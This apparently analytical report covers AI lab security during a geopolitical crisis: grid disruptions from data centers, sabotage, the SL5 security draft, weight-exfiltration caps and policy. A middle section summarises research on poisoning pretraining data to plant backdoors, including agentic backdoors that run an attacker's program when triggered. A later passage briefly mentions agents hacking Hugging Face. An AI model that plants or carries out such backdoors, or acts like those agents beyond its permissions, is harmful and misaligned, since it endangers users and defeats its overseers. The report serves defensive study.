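A grid failure stops computing only when a site's batteries and generators give out. Data centers can disrupt the grid much faster, as grid operators in Virginia learned on the evening of July 10, 2024. A lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment cut the current and then tried several times to restore it, which is normal practice because most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the area's voltage dropped sharply six times within 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

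Nearby data centers responded to a series of voltage drops by moving about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, to their own backup systems. No utility had disconnected them. NERC found that some of their controls count voltage drops and switch the site to backup power if several occur close together. The site then stays off the grid until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at once partway through the series and did not return for hours.

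The computers kept running, but the grid suddenly had far more generation than demand. This raised the grid's frequency, which operators hold close to 60 hertz, and voltage also rose because less power was flowing through the lines. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024. The size of the loss worried NERC because planners had long prepared for losing a big power plant but not for losing so many customers at once.

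A larger load transfer happened two years later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) described it for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | A failed lightning arrester on one line | A conductor that pulled loose on one line |
| Demand that left the grid | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
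| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return of the demand | After hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

In the 2026 loss, nearly 3,000 megawatts of demand disconnected first, which pushed the voltage up, and about a minute later the high voltage caused roughly 1,100 more to disconnect. PJM serves around 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites, so a single faulty line led to a loss equal to more than a third of that total. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said of the data centers that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". The owners may not see a problem, because, as POWER Magazine notes, the strain on generators and voltage doesn't show up as a fault in a data center's own records.

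Regulators have moved from advice toward rules. NERC published its review of the 2024 event in January 2025. That September it asked utilities what they were doing about such customers, and found that most lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 it issued an alert of its most serious grade, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert's seven actions included modeling how each site responds to a disturbance, testing the site before it connects, and setting up direct communication between its staff and the grid's operators. Utilities had to report their progress but faced no penalty if they did not act. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it issued the alert partly because it had also seen computing sites' demand swing up and down within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

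Binding standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts on lines of 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In the spring, NERC had proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in November.

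NERC planned to leave the central question of how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate before disconnecting to a later standard in 2027. PJM has asked to set such a requirement sooner. Its rule would apply to new sites from January 16, 2027 and give existing ones a year to comply. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event (PJM, 2026). The rule would also require data centers to be less cautious, since their controls disconnect early to protect expensive equipment.

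Neither event caused a blackout, though an accident on one line is only a mild test of the grid. The link between data centers and the grid makes sabotage harder to contain, because an attack meant only to stop a rival's chips might also disturb the power supply of millions of people. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 megawatts of additional demand from large computing sites by 2030, so the possible side effects of such an attack are growing.

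### Poisoned data and other quiet sabotage

An attacker might quietly sabotage a lab by planting misleading documents in its training data, altering software so that calculations go slightly wrong, or changing test results so that researchers abandon a method that works. Good public evidence exists only for attacks on training data, because researchers can poison their own models without harming anyone.

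In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested whether poisoning becomes harder as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. In each of these documents, a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. This was meant to teach the model to write normally until it met the phrase and then produce nonsense.

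Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had raised the perplexity of triggered text by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. In a second experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

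Making a model output gibberish would be little more than a nuisance to its owner. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested something closer to what a state would want. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used normal, clean training to turn each model into an agent that could run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One kind of trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which could already be present on the victim's machine. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

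| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would mean a success rate of about 8% per try. An attacker with one chance would usually fail, but an agent that thousands of people use all day would give an attacker many chances.

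Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Before the further training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The two experiments used very different amounts of poison. A share of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues still saw some success at 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' success rates also rose with model size. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in frontier models, which are many times larger than any in either study. But neither study gives a reason to expect that size alone will protect them.

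Poisoning training data requires no access to the lab, only text on the public web that the lab later collects. It would be of little use to a state that started only when a crisis began, because the documents have to be online before the lab gathers its data, and months can pass before the finished model reaches users. The attacker also can't be sure that the lab's filters will miss the documents. It could test the trigger on a public model, but not on one the lab kept to itself. And since American and Chinese labs both train on text from the public web, a careless attacker might poison its own country's models as well.

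Defenders have no reliable way to find such documents. Thiergart and colleagues call detecting them an open research problem and say the best current measures fall short against sophisticated attackers. Their draft would hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people had checked it. They also warn that an attacker who tampered with both software and data could do more harm than by tampering with either alone.

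The evidence on tampered software and altered results consists mostly of expert opinion. A specialist with experience of state hacking told Gladstone that someone had compromised software libraries used by leading labs, on purpose or by accident, in several known incidents. A lab can look for corrupted calculations by repeating part of a training run on different machines and comparing the numbers. This takes extra computing time and won't reveal corruption if both sets of machines run the same altered software.

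### Sabotage or a fault?

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta reported that the run behind its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A few more caused by a saboteur would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

How suspicious a failure should seem depends on what else is going on. To take invented numbers, suppose that one failure in 1,000 is deliberate in peacetime, and that investigators find a sign that is five times as common in sabotage as in accidents. The chance of sabotage is then only about 0.5%. If a crisis raised the share of deliberate failures to one in 20, the same sign would raise the chance to about 21%. A broken part that warrants little concern in peacetime could therefore warrant an urgent response in a crisis, though even then an accident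 would be nearly four times as likely as sabotage.

In November 2026 the United States faced a small version of this problem. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on hurried repairs to software flaws. Many organizations were making such repairs because AI had found so many flaws.

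Clusters like this can arise by chance. If major outages happened at random, at an average of one a week, a week with five or more would turn up in about one year out of six. Clusters can also have an innocent common cause, which in this case may have been the rush to install repairs. Both explanations would apply in a crisis, when defenders would cause faults themselves by hurriedly changing passwords, installing updates and disconnecting equipment. The official finding also came within a few days, which is enough time to rule out crude malware but not necessarily hackers who delete their traces, some of whom have gone unnoticed in American networks for years.

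Physical damage is easier to investigate, but the work still takes time. After the July 2026 event, the utility Dominion found that the loose conductor had probably overheated because someone had tightened the bolts on a connection incorrectly. It inspected the line's other bolts, X-rayed similar fittings and found nothing else wrong. It presented this preliminary explanation two weeks after the event and expected to finish its formal analysis in September. Wharton and Dominion gave no sign that they suspected sabotage. In a crisis, leaders might have to decide how to respond before they had even a preliminary explanation, and knowing how a part failed would not fully settle whether someone had caused the failure deliberately.

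One of the seven actions in NERC's May 2026 alert is to install fault recorders at large computing sites. These devices record the power supply continuously, and in more detail when something goes wrong. Engineers can use the records to tell whether trouble began on the grid or inside the site. Gladstone argued that security should at least be good enough for the victim to identify the attacker, so that a threat of retaliation would be credible.

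Some harm would leave no record. If China quietly held back transformers and generators, as Gladstone expected, buyers would probably blame the delays on high demand or shipping problems. They would usually be right, because the queue for this equipment is already years long.

### Checkpoints, spare sites and on-site power

Labs already protect their training runs against ordinary faults by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state. If a lab saves one every hour and keeps copies elsewhere, it loses about half an hour of computing on average in a sudden failure. A saboteur who cuts the power therefore destroys little work, but the lab can't use its chips while the site is down.

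Checkpoints help much less against corruption that goes unnoticed. If an attacker begins to corrupt a 90-day run on day 20 and the lab finds out on the last day, every checkpoint since day 20 is suspect. The lab then has to repeat 70 days of work, or possibly the whole run if it doesn't know when the corruption began. Keeping old checkpoints and testing them regularly can narrow the damage, but storing them all is expensive, and a backdoor would pass the usual tests.

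Adding sites makes a lab more resilient only if the sites don't fail together. As the Virginia events showed, dozens of data centers with different owners can respond to the same fault on the same line. Sites in different regions could still be waiting for transformers from the same factory. Distance also makes spying easier. Former government hackers told Gladstone that even private fiber-optic links between distant data centers are highly vulnerable to established state techniques, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encryption can protect such links against the strongest states. Spreading out is the better choice for serving users, which needs little traffic between sites. Training needs more, so a lab may have to choose between protecting a run from theft and protecting it from disruption.

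On-site power plants would let a data center keep running through a blackout and remove its demand from a strained grid. Gladstone thought that a determined government could quickly install 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines at one location, enough for about two million H100s, if it set aside environmental rules. But turbines need scarce replacement parts and a gas supply, which a saboteur could also interrupt. New gas plants of several hundred megawatts were taking five to seven years, and Gladstone's energy experts estimated that the fastest possible time was just over two years, without permit or equipment delays. A lab that wants its own power in a crisis therefore has to order the plant years in advance.

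## Defenses designed for the strongest attackers, and how long they take to build

Strong protection against theft also takes years to prepare. The most detailed plan is the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, in which Thiergart and colleagues describe what a lab would need to withstand a top-priority state operation. They wrote it for a task force run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists lab decision-makers, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders among its participants.

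This first version covers only what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds these measures to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organizations already follow. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept rules that would be unworkable for a public chatbot.

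### From an isolated network to screened supplies

The lab would first move all work on its most capable models to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It could still connect several buildings, including city offices, over encrypted links. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

Within this network, the lab would set up sealed zones called weight enclaves for every system that handles the weights directly. Training, answering requests, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings would all happen there. An enclave would run only software that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody could write and try out code inside it. Quick experiments, including those that AI models design, would run on restricted machines elsewhere in the network.

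A hardware device would limit how much data could leave an enclave each second. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if an intruder has beaten the other defenses undetected.

The AI chips also need protection. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor manages them and may be able to read their memory, so an intruder who controls the server could copy the weights. The draft calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves, shut the server's processor out of their memory, encrypt the traffic between chips and refuse unsigned code. Today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks on the chip. Designers have to include such features before a chip goes into production, so a lab must persuade its chipmakers to add them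 years in advance.

All equipment on the network, including staff terminals, would sit in rooms that meet American standards for handling secret intelligence. The rooms would normally have no windows, and shielding would block the computers' radio emissions. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors and leave their phones outside.

The lab would sort its jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Employees at the lowest level would have a background check, repeated every 18 months. From the third level they would report foreign contacts, and at the fourth they would give notice of travel. The few people with custody of the weights, at the fifth level, would face interviews, close monitoring, a new check every 13 months and restrictions after leaving the company. Only they could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs.

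Finally, the lab would keep an inventory of suppliers, X-ray critical parts for signs of tampering, and test a sample of each batch of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. It would also screen outside data for poisoned documents.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three unresolved questions that could change the whole design. One is whether a private company can vet people well enough. It can check records legally available to employers, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Another is whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data.

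The third question is whether long-distance links between sites can be made safe against a state. Under the draft, weight enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. Ordinary training could not run that way. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange drives once a day.

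Smaller unresolved issues could also delay a lab. Chips with the required features may not arrive in time. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may not allow the monitoring that the draft requires, and there is no agreed way to vet foreign employees. The lab's own security chief would certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives without a government inspector. They also don't set a number for the cap on outgoing data, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants to delay a thief.

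### What a cap on outgoing data can protect

The time a thief needs to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Five terabytes of weights is 40 trillion bits, and a one-megabyte document, enough for about 160,000 words of research notes, is 8 million.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 5 terabytes of weights | Time to copy a 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
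| 1 gigabit per second | 11 hours | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 46 days | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 463 days | 8 seconds |

At the slowest of these speeds, a thief who started copying the weights on the first day of a crisis would have less than a tenth of them after six weeks. But the same cap would barely delay the theft of the document. Delaying it by even one day would take a cap of about 93 bits per second, roughly half the speed at which people read.

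The figures for weights are also optimistic. A thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, and finish in 116 days instead of 463. The thief could also start long before the crisis. The cap doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and five terabytes fit on a pocket-sized one, so the cap's value depends on the searches at the door.

The cap has to leave enough bandwidth for the model's useful work. If 10,000 AI agents each send out 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, they need 16 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that whole allowance could copy the weights in 29 days. A service sending 30 tokens a second to each of 10 million people would need 9.6 gigabits per second, enough to copy the weights in about 70 minutes. The cap is therefore much better suited to a model that a lab uses only internally than to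 one it sells. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as sending out only a model's final answer and deleting the reasoning behind it.

The cap also does little against sabotage. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model has to get something into the enclave, so the checks on incoming code and data matter more.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND's report on algorithmic secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers secrets that a cap on data can't protect. At SL2, a lab already keeps its weights only on servers, so they can't be stolen from laptops or phones. It can't confine ideas to servers, because researchers need them to do their work. Even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak in conversation.

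Most of the report's 44 routes also apply to weights, and the new ones mostly involve people seeing or hearing something. An attacker can watch offices from outside, place cameras or microphones inside, or read a screen over someone's shoulder on a train. An attacker could also poison a lab's training data so that the finished model reveals the lab's own methods. An AI coding assistant with access to everything may also accidentally show one team's secret work to another.

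The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that no one person can give it all away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for secrets, each adding to the measures that protect weights at the same level.

| Level | How the lab divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special division | Standard tools for detecting intruders |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted laptops, security training, exit procedures |
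| 3 | Formal compartments with code names and lists of members | No personal devices, clear desks, software that flags unusual behavior |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Reporting of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments | Government-style clearances, no remote work, housing on site |

The burden on staff rises steeply after level 3. Level 5 suits AI research especially poorly, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND's experts mostly agreed on the first two levels but not on the physical measures at the top. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence agencies considered them essential against a state.

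A lab doesn't have to guard every idea equally, because some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them independently. A crisis might therefore justify protecting a few recent discoveries very strictly, if the lab has already decided which ones.

### A vault for finished models

A trained model that only has to answer questions is much easier to protect than a whole research program. In August 2026, RAND published a design for a building that would house such a model, which it calls a secure inference data center. The design divides the building's systems into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, so a link that brings in requests can't carry the model's weights out. For the most critical parts, engineers would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves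 as its designers specified.

The protection comes from giving up functions that customers take for granted. RAND's design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, not for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a March 2026 talk, describes a similar design with no networking and very few people on site. Its users would have to tolerate delays and periods without service. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit.

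Such a vault might be useful in a crisis because a lab could move a finished model into it and keep using the model there. Nevo proposed that small government prototypes serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. A model in one of them could still help a military staff with planning, but an operator couldn't connect it to the internet to hunt for intruders on other networks. Someone would have to build the vault before the crisis. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and run with help from companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

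### Building time and warning time

The SL5 task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Meeting this goal depends on several suppliers. Nevo's proposed national program would take two to three years. The choices labs make now will limit what they can do then, because security is simpler and cheaper to build into a data center from the start, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues. A lab that opens an ordinary data center in 2027 may have to rebuild it to reach SL5.

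Published views differ on how much warning a war over Taiwan would give. A 2022 Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that China would have to mobilize fully for a major war, which would give reliable warning signs. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* cites the opposite view, from *The Washington Post*, that China would probably try a massive attack with little warning. Both could be right, since other governments might see the preparations for months without knowing the day of the attack.

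*The Washington Post* reported on December 3, 2021, that American intelligence expected a Russian offensive against Ukraine early in 2022, and the invasion began 12 weeks later. If a lab had begun a six-month switch to SL5 on the day of that report, it would have finished about 14 weeks after the invasion began. The lab would also have had to believe the warning, which many European governments did not.

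Signs of trouble around Taiwan are harder to read because China's forces are so active in normal times. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute played out four ways China might try to take control of the island, from subversion to invasion. Its *The Taiwan scenarios 2* reports that some signs would appear beforehand but might be hard to tell from routine pressure. In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said that China was close to being able to hide the start of an attack behind an exercise. The Daily Signal's *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (2026) quotes American intelligence agencies' annual assessment that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline. The article also reports that Taiwanese officials had recently counted more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in the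 area.

A crisis can begin with less warning than an invasion, because no one has to plan it. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days, which is too little time to prepare a data center's defenses.

If labs wait for a clear sign, they will probably enter a crisis with the defenses they already have. If they act on unclear signs, they may spend long periods under strict rules because of false alarms. For example, if only one alarm in ten led to a real crisis, and a lab followed strict rules for three months after each alarm, it would spend two and a half years under those rules to be ready for one crisis.

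### What a lab could do in days

A lab without SL5 could still quickly make itself harder to attack. The steps below need little new equipment, but each one disrupts the lab's work.

| Step | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Close outside access and all but essential accounts | Using stolen passwords or a contractor's login | Slower work, and fewer people who can fix a fault |
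| Move weights not in use to encrypted offline drives | Copying or deleting them over the network | No work with those models; the drives need guards |
| Limit outgoing traffic | Copying weights quickly | Slower service for customers |
| Pause training and freeze software changes | Tampering with a run or planting code in an update | Idle chips, and known flaws left unfixed |

Taking weights offline suits models that the lab has not released. The lab could easily reverse the decision, since loading five terabytes from a drive that reads a gigabyte per second takes less than an hour and a half. Doing the same to a model that customers are using would shut off their service, and in a crisis those customers may include the armed forces. A strong hacking model would also be hard to take offline, because the lab's own security team would want it most when the lab was under attack.

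A pause is the most expensive step. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips waste $4.8 million a day, so managers have a reason to delay pausing, or even isolating a few suspect machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that common security standards were not written for AI training, where the cost of lost computing time makes it harder to contain an intruder.

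Limiting outgoing traffic quickly means changing settings on existing network equipment. An intruder who controls that equipment can undo the changes, which is why the SL5 draft requires a separate hardware device. None of the emergency steps would find an intruder who was already inside or recover a stolen copy of the model weights. They would also make the few people who kept access more valuable to an attacker, since those people would be the only way in.

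Rehearsing a crisis response costs much less than building new defenses. In peacetime, a lab can decide who has the authority to cut the network connection at any hour, which models go offline first, and how the remaining staff will reach one another. In a crisis that lasts only days, those decisions might save more time than any piece of equipment.

### What only governments can supply

No company can meet every part of SL5 on its own. Only governments can search intelligence files on a job candidate. American law also lets agencies share classified warnings only with people who hold clearances, and few lab employees do. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart called American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry. Nevo wants agencies to speed up clearances for key staff and to report regularly on plots to steal or sabotage AI. Nevo also suggests the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory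 Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, as a model for screening private employees.

The government also controls some of the best equipment. Only agencies and their contractors can get the strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies, or use a program that supplies chips from trusted factories. Nevo also suggests having the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with their own secret techniques. Commercial testing firms don't have those techniques, so they can't imitate a state this way.

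A lab can hire guards, but only a government can promise to send soldiers. Deterrence is even harder for a company. American law doesn't let a victim hack its attacker, and a company can't impose sanctions or threaten a foreign state. A lab can make an attack less likely to succeed and the attacker more likely to be caught, but its government largely decides what the attacker would lose.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to each company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, as energy and water already are, and to expand the sharing of threat information. Volt Typhoon's long presence in the networks of energy and water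 companies shows that the designation alone doesn't keep intruders out.

### What American law provides

American law punishes the theft of trade secrets, as in Linwei Ding's case, but that helps only after the loss. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of protection.

Federal policy has so far relied on cooperation. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments, and that it ruled out mandatory licenses before release. The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. Export rules can stop a company from sending weights abroad, but they don't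 stop spies from stealing them. By October the administration had a further framework for AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

NIST has started on the technical side with a July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out the administration's promise of new standards for high-security AI data centers. The program of a NIST (2026) workshop on the subject included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's standards usually bind private companies only if a law or contract says so.

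Most of the bills in Congress respond to other problems. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one that would have NIST help companies against distillation, which does not involve breaking in. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, one of the main proposals on frontier AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules might help against spies too. The FRONTIER Act was not law as of December 4, and its revised text sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news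 site Transformer.

In a November report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. But the report was mostly about Chinese open models spreading through the American economy, and the first of its five groups of recommendations was to build an American alternative.

### The case against heavy lockdown

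The strongest objections to SL5 are that it would slow research, and some come from people who want SL5. Thiergart warned in a talk that dividing information as strictly as American secret programs do would have a prohibitive effect on productivity. Moving engineers next to remote data centers would also be very hard, because they don't want to live in the desert.

As an invented example, consider a lab that leads its rivals by eight months, where a lockdown would slow research by 20% and a theft would erase the whole lead. A year of lockdown would set the lab back 2.4 months, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a 30% chance of happening that year. A six-week lockdown would set the lab back just over a week, and would be worthwhile if the chance of theft in that time were about 4%. A stolen model may not close the gap for a thief short of chips,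 which would make a lockdown harder to justify. Even so, a short lockdown is easier to justify than a long one, so a lab would prefer a defense that it could switch on for a crisis, and the six months this takes are a serious weakness.

Strict vetting could also drive away some of the labs' best people. Full American clearances are generally open only to citizens, and Thiergart estimated that an extremely high share of the labs' technical staff are foreign, some of them irreplaceable. China has the larger pool of AI talent, so an American lab that turned foreigners away would lose one of its main advantages. Dismissing researchers because of their nationality could even make theft easier, because they would leave with a grievance, and RAND's experts thought that even amateurs could get secrets from former employees.

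China faces the same choice. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Such advice protects what researchers know, but it cuts them off from foreign colleagues and may encourage the most mobile to leave for good.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that something is wrong inside a lab. At the fourth of RAND's levels for secrets, a lab would review what its staff publish and post on social media. Under the SL5 draft, people with custody of the weights would accept restrictions that last after they leave, and outside experts would need an escort to examine a model. Employees in separate compartments might each see one worrying result and never learn that a colleague had seen another. Brass-Gershovich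 and colleagues include whistleblower protection from the second level up, but it would help only if those employees were allowed to tell somebody outside their compartment.

Competition makes all these costs harder to accept. Nevo expects a lab that invests heavily in security on its own to fall behind rivals that don't, which gives each lab a reason to wait for the others. A government could remove that reason by requiring all its labs to reach the same level of security at the same time, but it could not impose this requirement on labs in the rival country.
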